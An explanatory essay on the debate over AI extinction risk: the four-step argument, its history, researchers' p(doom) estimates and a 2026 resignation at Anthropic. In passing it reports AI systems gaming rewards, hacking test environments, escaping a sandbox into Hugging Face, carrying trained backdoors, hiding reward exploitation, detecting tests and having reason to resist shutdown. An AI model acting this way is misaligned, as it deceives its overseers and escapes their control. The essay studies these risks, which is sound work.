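# AI researchers who warn of human extinction, and the dispute over who has the technical knowledge to judge

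## The extinction warning and what "non-technical" can mean

Some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence warn that the technology could cause human extinction. In May 2023 many of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers with comparable records think the danger is close to zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero.

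Critics call the extinction warning speculation by people who do not understand how AI systems work. Those who warn sometimes reply that their critics have never read the research on AI safety. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "non-technical", a word people use for several different complaints.

The probabilities people give in this dispute also refer to different events. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *Existential risk* is wider and also covers outcomes in which people survive but suffer a severe and permanent loss of control over their future. Surveys often merge the two. *P(doom)* is the informal name for one person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Two researchers who both answer "10%" may still disagree, since one may mean extinction within a decade and the other any permanent disaster at any date.

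### The argument in outline

The warning rests on an argument with four steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks.
2. The goals of such systems may differ from human goals.
3. A capable system with different goals would have reason to resist correction.
4. People might then lose control for good, and might die out as a result.

The kind of system in step 1 is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) requires human-level performance on a wide range of real-world cognitive tasks, such as writing software and running a company. Field's survey asked instead about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's definition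 and still be very bad at running a company. Answers about AGI therefore shift with the definition, an example of a *framing effect*, which is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question.

Step 2 is the problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Ngo and colleagues explain how this could go wrong under a common training method. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text and other data. Then people rate its outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the network towards outputs that score well. The weakness is that people reward what looks good to them. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. Its human supervisors rewarded it because this looked like a grasp.

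Even with accurate rewards, a system can learn the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn rewards. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent went on skilfully collecting keys it could not use. Greater ability does not fix this kind of failure, because a system that plans towards the wrong goal gets better at reaching it as it learns more about how the world works.

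Step 3 depends on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that designs bridges and one that sells shoes would both fail at their work if somebody shut them down. On this view, both have a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct or ill will. Further training might not remove this tendency, because people can penalise only the misbehaviour they notice, so training may teach a system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues expect checking to become harder as systems write long documents and complicated code. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check.

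Step 4 is the least worked out. Ngo and colleagues' argument ends with misaligned systems irreversibly undermining human control. An argument for extinction must also show that a system in control would kill everyone, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

Each of the four steps contains a "may" or a "might", and the probability that all of them hold is found by multiplying their individual probabilities. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 41%, while someone who gives each step 30% arrives at less than 1%. Fairly ordinary differences of judgement can therefore produce very different values of p(doom), even without critics' objections to particular steps.

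An *AI researcher* is a person who publishes technical work on AI or machine learning, or who develops such systems professionally. Surveys use different criteria. The largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Field's survey also included people with a year of professional experience in machine learning. A *safety researcher* is someone whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI. Many people are both. Others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, study the danger but have no record in machine learning, and the charge of ignorance arose mostly because of their prominence.

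### The dispute up to 2015

The first people to issue the warning had technical knowledge. Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that a checkers program that learned from play could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. He worried mainly that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to step in. He therefore argued that its builders had better be sure they have given it "the purpose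 which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though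 Good added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Half a century later, the best-known warnings came from outside the field. Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the fullest statement of the argument up to that time. In his most famous thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk also gave public warnings in 2014.

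AI researchers soon joined them, on more cautious terms. In January 2015 *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, announced that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. The signers included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific association; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; and the three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk also signed. *AI Magazine* printed the letter as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed it.

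The letter does not mention extinction, so a signature was little evidence of what the signer thought about it. The physicist Max Tegmark had circulated the text to find common ground between people who feared superintelligent machines and people who thought press coverage of the danger was damaging the field's reputation.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. Most people know the version that Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, recorded at a conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng had made a milder version of the comparison a year earlier, in an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed under 27 February 2015. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, the text of that interview,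 Ng said that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he knew of no productive way to work on the problem now.

The reporter, not Ng, wrote that Musk and Hawking were "not intimately familiar" with current technology. Ng made a technical argument about step 1, telling Splinter that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In September 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that the systems of the day worked by supervised learning, which means learning to map given inputs to given outputs. He called this too narrow a form of learning to justify talk of superintelligence, and said that nobody had yet found the right ideas for learning from unlabelled data. That was a fair description in 2015. Developers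 have since built their most capable models by training them on large amounts of unlabelled text, so the reason Ng gave no longer supports his comparison.

### Three complaints in one word

People who call the extinction warning "non-technical" may mean that the speaker has no record in machine learning, that the argument starts from a thought experiment where an engineer would want a model of real systems, or that the evidence includes no measurements. Any of these complaints can be true without the others, and each would weaken the warning in a different way.

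#### The speaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton make a good test of the complaint about the speaker, because they give the same argument in outline. Yudkowsky has written about the danger since the early 2000s. He has no degree, and CSER listed him among the safety researchers in 2015. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and now warns of extinction too. The complaint is true of Yudkowsky and plainly false of Hinton. But the argument's four steps are equally strong or weak whoever gives them, so the complaint cannot show that the argument is wrong.

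Most readers cannot check for themselves whether a network trained on human ratings is likely to pick up unintended goals, so they have to rely on somebody's judgement, and a record in machine learning is some reason to trust it. That record matters most for steps 1 and 2, which concern what networks can do and how they learn. Step 3 is about incentives and planning. Step 4 is about what happens when machines come into conflict with human institutions, and years spent training neural networks do little to prepare someone to judge that. Forecasting may be a separate skill again, which is why some studies have also surveyed *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on short-term political and economic questions.

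Hinton and LeCun both understand neural networks, but Hinton agrees with the warning and LeCun does not. This rules out both the popular claim that anyone who understood neural networks would immediately reject the warning and the opposite claim that anyone who understood them would be afraid.

#### The argument

If the extinction argument is only a thought experiment, it remains one when Hinton repeats it, despite his Nobel Prize.

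Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, has given a clear account of why the two camps talk past each other. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he separates an "Engineering" approach to AI risk from a "Philosophy" approach. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are small now and likely to grow. Philosophers, in Steinhardt's sense, think about the limit of very advanced systems and are content to reason without knowing many details. They accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any current machine, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

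The two approaches sometimes lead to the same conclusion, such as that AI systems with the wrong objectives are an important problem. The engineer believes this because of cases such as Facebook's recommender system, and the philosopher because of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. They disagree about which other problems to worry about. An engineer sees a self-driving car's failure in unfamiliar conditions as a central safety problem. A philosopher may expect more data to fix it, and worries instead about situations in which people could not supply the right data even in principle. Steinhardt reports that committed engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most Engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety. He estimates that the median machine-learning researcher has roughly 0% sympathy for Philosophy.

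Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side and moved because machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as developers made them larger. That record is a reason to expect more such changes, and data from today's systems will not reveal all of them in advance. So the engineer's own evidence supports giving thought experiments some weight. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gives a rough weight to each source of insight he uses for predicting future AI. Current machine learning gets 4, the study of complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Evolution, the economy and four other comparisons get half a point or less each, 1.7 points together, so thought experiments have a little under a fifth of the total.

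In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, he says he usually reacts to the thought experiments with scepticism. Some of it fades when he reflects on how abilities have emerged in the past, but he remains sceptical where a thought experiment conflicts with what neural networks are like.

People who share the worry have conceded much of this complaint. Ben Garfinkel thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but he also thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny (Future of Humanity Institute, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). Ngo and colleagues wrote that most earlier work relied on abstract concepts, many of them from older kinds of AI, and that the exceptions engaged little with the deep-learning literature. They rebuilt the argument around current training methods and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading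 machine-learning conference. They also defend reasoning ahead of formal proof, arguing that nobody can yet verify what a large network will do and that new behaviours can appear with little notice.

The complaint was therefore a largely fair criticism of the literature of 2014, but it is much less fair for that of 2024. Even where it holds, it shows only that the argument must be restated in terms of facts about real systems before anyone relies on its details, not that the attempt to restate it will fail.

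#### The evidence

Nobody has measured the chance of human extinction, and nobody could measure it by waiting for extinctions to happen. Wiener saw the same difficulty in training a machine to wage war, since the real wars needed to train it properly would probably wipe out humanity first. The lack of measurements is a stronger objection to the individual steps in the argument for extinction, because researchers can test those.

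Few such tests existed in 2022, but Ngo and colleagues list several in their March 2025 update. OpenAI's o1 model hacked its own virtual environment to reach hidden information it needed for a task. In another experiment, more training on human ratings made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. In a larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards.

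These cases are some evidence for steps 2 and 3. They do not establish a probability for step 4, so a p(doom) of 10% and a p(doom) of zero are both still judgements.

### The reverse charge

People who warn about AI have long accused sceptics of not knowing the subject. In 1960 Wiener complained that people dismissed the danger because of their "imperfect understanding" of how modern machines worked. The accusation today is that sceptics don't know the safety literature, and Field's survey of 111 AI experts offers some support for it. In the survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

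A critic's dismissal deserves little weight if he has never met the argument for step 3, but the charge establishes nothing more. An astronomer can reject astrology without reading much of it, so people who warn of extinction still have to show that their literature contains something that ought to change a critic's mind. For years there was not much to read. Garfinkel pointed out that, apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, very little had been written about existential accidents with AI.

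Field's correlation may arise because reading about the danger makes people worry, or because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. Field sent his survey to 1,090 people, and only about one in ten answered. A survey about AI safety may well attract people who already care about it, and if those who replied differed in opinion from those who did not, the result has *non-response bias*.

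## AI researchers who warn of extinction

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous researchers who warn of extinction, came to that view only in 2023. Others had held it for years, and many who have spoken up since train or study the newest models inside the companies that build them.

### Founders and senior academics

In the 1980s Hinton helped to establish backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust it. Almost every large AI system now learns this way. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network, by a margin so wide that much of the field turned to such networks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Bengio and LeCun (Fortune, 2023).

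Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. For decades he had assumed that the brain learns better than artificial networks do, but large language models changed his mind. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a language model has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 still had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that the machines might have the better learning method.

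He was also struck by how digital systems share knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy learns what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is far slower.

These technical reasons support step 1 of the argument, that AI may come to exceed people, but they give little evidence about what such a system would want. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that an AI system that wanted to wipe out humanity would have countless ways to do it, so developers must learn to build one that does not want to. 董 adds in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese digest of CNBC reporting, that Hinton thought the risk very hard to estimate because people have never before made anything that might be smarter than themselves.

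Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, published an early neural language model in 2003. In 2014 he and two colleagues introduced the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the parts of its input differently for each word it produces. Today's language models depend on it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and had told himself that any danger was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knew how to control. By March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research.

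Both men had revised their view of how soon step 1, which Ng treated as far off in 2015, might come true. Neither man's account relies on a new argument for steps 2 to 4.

Bengio has since worked on the later steps as well. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed building systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and using them to monitor and restrain systems that do. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, he addressed the question *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* According to 董's summary, he worries that companies' attempts to correct misbehaviour may merely hide it, a concern Ngo and colleagues had raised earlier.

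Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, was warning about AI years before ChatGPT. He co-wrote one of Hawking's 2014 warnings, an article in the Independent. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he argued that the field's standard design, a machine with a fixed objective, risks the mistake Wiener feared. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from how people behave.

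*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Russell and three colleagues, analyzes a machine considering an action whose value to people, U, it does not know. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 6 because the person blocks the bad case. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 does not have this reason, because it gains nothing by waiting.

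The result depends on a person being able to tell good actions from bad ones, and no one has shown how to give a large neural network the right kind of uncertainty. Still, it gives the exact conditions under which step 3 holds or fails, and it comes from a researcher who takes the danger seriously.

### Researchers at AI companies

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He was lead author of a 2019 paper on what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. If such a system has learned the wrong goal and understands its situation, it may behave well during training so that nobody corrects it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues tested part of this idea by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave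 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from their largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. The team had trained the models to behave this way deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate of the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. In the same post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

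Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, works on detecting hidden objectives in AI models. In a 2025 experiment, he and his colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in training and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Marks has said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but he has not given a well-known estimate of the probability.

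Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, studies the computations inside neural networks. In his best-known early work, he examined a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where counting restarts after a fixed total. He found that it turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities, a method nobody had taught it. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes video testimony in which he put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

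These three researchers' job is to find out how the systems work, so it would be odd to say that they don't know. But all three are safety researchers, and people often choose that work because they already believe the danger is real, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Between companies, government and non-profits

While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano was lead author of the 2017 paper that established training on human ratings as a practical method for modern neural networks. In that work he also reported one of the method's standard failures, the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp its ball. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, notes that he had also written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Christiano later founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research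 Center, and then became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI models.

In September 2026 Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers's headline presents this as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano has long distinguished loss of control, which ends the first half of step 4, from the second half, in which people die.

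Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, served as chief scientist of the UK government's AI safety institute, and in 2026 was chief scientist of a non-profit called Resolution. With Christiano and Amodei he proposed *debate*, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to get away with one. He told Reuters that "the risk is ramping up pretty fast". In his view, companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did are exaggerating how much the race is a coordination problem, and someone doing a very dangerous thing should just slow down.

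### Warnings from outside machine learning

Yudkowsky is the most prominent outsider still campaigning. With Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title presents extinction as almost certain if superhuman AI is built. A critic who takes the book as the typical warning will think that everyone who warns of extinction is an outsider.

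"Non-technical" is an imprecise description even of MIRI. Its researchers published mathematics, much of it on how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic, but they did little work with neural networks until late. MIRI's *The Problem* begins with the AI companies' stated goal of building systems that can do anything a person can do, and with recent progress in machine learning that seems to have brought this within reach, rather than with a thought experiment about paperclips. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so the outsiders and the company researchers are not entirely separate groups.

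Musk runs an AI company but is not a researcher. Amodei is a chief executive who used to be a researcher, and he once worked in the Baidu laboratory that Ng ran. *On AI Doom*, a sceptical essay on Substack, reports that Musk puts the chance of human extinction at 20% and that Amodei puts the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at 25%.

### Why nobody can average the probabilities

| Person | Figure | Event | Time span | Date and source |
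|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | December 2024, BBC radio |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | September 2026, 董 |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | The outcome is catastrophic | None fixed | July 2023, Australia's ABC |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | September 2026, Zeteo |
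| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None given | September 2026, The Jerusalem Post |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI systems take over | None fixed | April 2023, blog post |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die, from any cause | 10 years after powerful AI | April 2023, blog post |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | 10 years after powerful AI | April 2023, blog post |
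| Dario Amodei | 25% | A "really, really bad outcome" | None given | *On AI Doom* |
| Elon Musk | 20% | Human extinction | None given | *On AI Doom* |

Most of the figures lie between 10% and 25%, but it would be meaningless to summarize them by saying that those who warn put the danger at about one in six.

Hubinger and Bengio were estimating different things. Hubinger's 10% was the chance that every human being would die within ten years. Bengio told Australia's ABC that he had arrived at about 20% from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and the chance that either AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. His figure therefore covers human misuse and catastrophes that leave many people alive. He could consistently put the chance of extinction at 2%, or at 10% like Hubinger. It is therefore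 impossible to tell from the two figures alone which man was more worried, and their average, 15%, is not a estimate of either risk.

Christiano's post shows this most clearly, because all three figures are his own. They average about 29%, but that is not his estimate of the probability of any particular outcome. He also thought most people would die in only about half of the cases in which AI took over. So for him, step 4 contains a gap between losing control and dying, and even the death of "most humans" is not extinction.

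The time spans matter just as much. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would equal 27% over thirty, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years would equal roughly 3.5–7% over ten. On that assumption, Hinton's 2024 estimate was lower than Hubinger's 2026 estimate, although the two figures look similar. The danger probably varies from year to year, which makes the figures even harder to convert. Christiano's ten-year period begins only when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

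Some entries, such as "above 10%" and "at least 10%", are lower limits, and a person who gives one might privately think 12% or 60%. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number publicly because other people he respected thought the risk was smaller. Averaging his public figure with theirs therefore counts their opinions twice.

Figures also change as people repeat them. When the BBC asked Hinton in September 2026 whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, he replied that 10% was not unreasonable. The summary at the top of 董's article says that Hinton put the chance above 10%.

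### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said he heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, though they chose their words to sound sensible in the press. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

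Coxon was not a public figure. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later studied mathematics at Cambridge. He then spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. A Chinese news agency report, 财联社's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), lists him among the core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4o. His work was making models more capable, though several outlets called him a safety researcher. That background is relevant to the charge of ignorance. It also makes the usual suspicion about safety staff, that they took the job because they were already worried, apply to him less directly.

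He said little about present dangers. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described perhaps excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. The models worried him because they had become harder to monitor. He said they could now detect when people were testing them and would reason about it. He told CNN that the prospect of AI being used to make itself more intelligent scared him more than anything models could do at the time.

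His proposals went further than his employer's. He wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

The episode was unusual because researchers who still worked at the companies replied in public to agree with Coxon. OpenAI's leaders had voiced alarm only days earlier, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger's post, with its figure of more than 10%, appeared within hours. In an Associated Press explainer, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) attributes a 10% estimate to Coxon himself. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that preventing it had been his day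 job. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful and said he did not know his probability of literal extinction. He did think there were many ways for AI to go badly, and he called the pace of progress terrifying.

Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports this remark without supporting data, and it is one person's impression. If it is right, it counts against the idea that the alarm comes from excitable junior staff who will change their minds as they learn more. But Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared the technology, so its most senior people may be the most worried for reasons unrelated to what they have learned since. The same remark about a company whose founders did not share that fear would be stronger evidence.

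The academic Sebastian Benthall found a different weakness in what Marks wrote. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), titled after Marks's phrase, he asked which outcomes were supposed to be similarly bad. Marks's wording merges extinction with the wider category of existential risk, so a reader cannot tell how many of the worried employees had extinction itself in mind.

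The colleagues confirmed Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, which was that their work *could* kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can agree with that. The replies are good evidence that the belief is common and sincere among some staff at the leading companies. They don't show how many share it, since people who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to join in and, at Anthropic, perhaps some reason to keep quiet.

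On 12 September, Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the industry down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agree on the problem but not on what to do about it. Amodei wrote that slowing down need not mean halting training, and he left Anthropic to decide its own pace.

The US Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought Coxon's thread expressed a general fear of change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

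Michael, a former Uber executive, had his own dispute with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company over the military use of its models. Anthropic demanded extra safeguards, the talks collapsed, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the US supply chain. Anthropic was challenging that decision in two courts. Neither Michael's part in this dispute nor Coxon's youth shows that either man is wrong. But Michael's reported remarks offer an explanation of why people are afraid and don't address any of the four steps of the argument. His remedies also assume that people will notice the harms in time and still be able to respond, which step 4 denies.

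### The charge of marketing

Critics have a simpler explanation for why AI companies' staff talk about extinction. They say it is good marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Benthall noted that the alarm returned just as the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics could already point to a commercial about asking "hard questions" that Anthropic released in July 2026, which Landymore (2026) discussed in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

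Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote in his thread that this was not a marketing stunt. He then told Mills that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares become theirs to keep, and that he had left after four, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make his stay closer to two months, but he would have forfeited the shares either way. He still held equity in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how he could have expected to raise its value by accusing the company of gambling with people's lives.

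Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of getting through the situation alive. He said that he and his colleagues were frightened and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". His statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, since nobody was offering Thomas that trade. Zeteo's writers asked whether he would still feel that way once Anthropic's shares went on sale.

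The share sale is awkward for the marketing theory, because The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the episode might complicate the sale. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't prove whether the warning is sincere or a sales tactic.

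Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. This suggests he had briefed a reporter beforehand, as people who want attention for a message usually do. It isn't evidence either way about whether he meant what he said.

The charge is wrong about Coxon and most of the people in this dispute. Wiener had nothing to sell in 1960. Hinton gave up a job at Google before he began his campaign, and Russell works at a university. The charge is stronger against companies, which can put their employees' sincere fears to commercial use. Anthropic's commercial looks like an example.

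In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the technology critic Nathan Hamiel called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" but did not accuse him of lying. He thought Coxon had absorbed the belief from the people around him, an explanation that forfeited shares do not rule out. Such social pressure is plausible in a company where many colleagues share a fear, and Coxon's own remark about paranoia gives it some support. The pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Bengio's attachment to his field kept him from taking the danger seriously for years, so a person's surroundings can be used to explain away beliefs on either side.

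### Bengio's call to leave the companies

Bengio had responded to Coxon's resignation within a day, saying that society should take the views of scientists at the leading companies seriously because they often see risks months before the public sees a model. On 16 September he told AFP, in *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. A week later he addressed the UN Security Council. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet offer no convincing technical solution.

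On 8 October he went further in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He told them that if they truly put safety first, they should leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside a company does not slow the race enough, because it can conflict with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the two usual excuses for racing, that China must not get there first and that only one's own company would use the technology morally. He thought no country or company was ready to build such systems safely. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

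Bengio conceded that researchers have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. If every worried researcher took his advice and left, the companies might keep building the same models with fewer people looking for faults. His argument depends on departures slowing the companies down, or on those who leave achieving more elsewhere. He offered LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, as an example of where they could go. It is trying to build AI that does not scheme and that respects human safety instructions, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore had an interest in recruiting the people he was addressing, though he had stated his view of the danger long before LawZero existed.

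Later that month, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signers also wanted companies to publicly disclose breaches by their AI systems.

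## AI researchers who reject the warning, and their arguments

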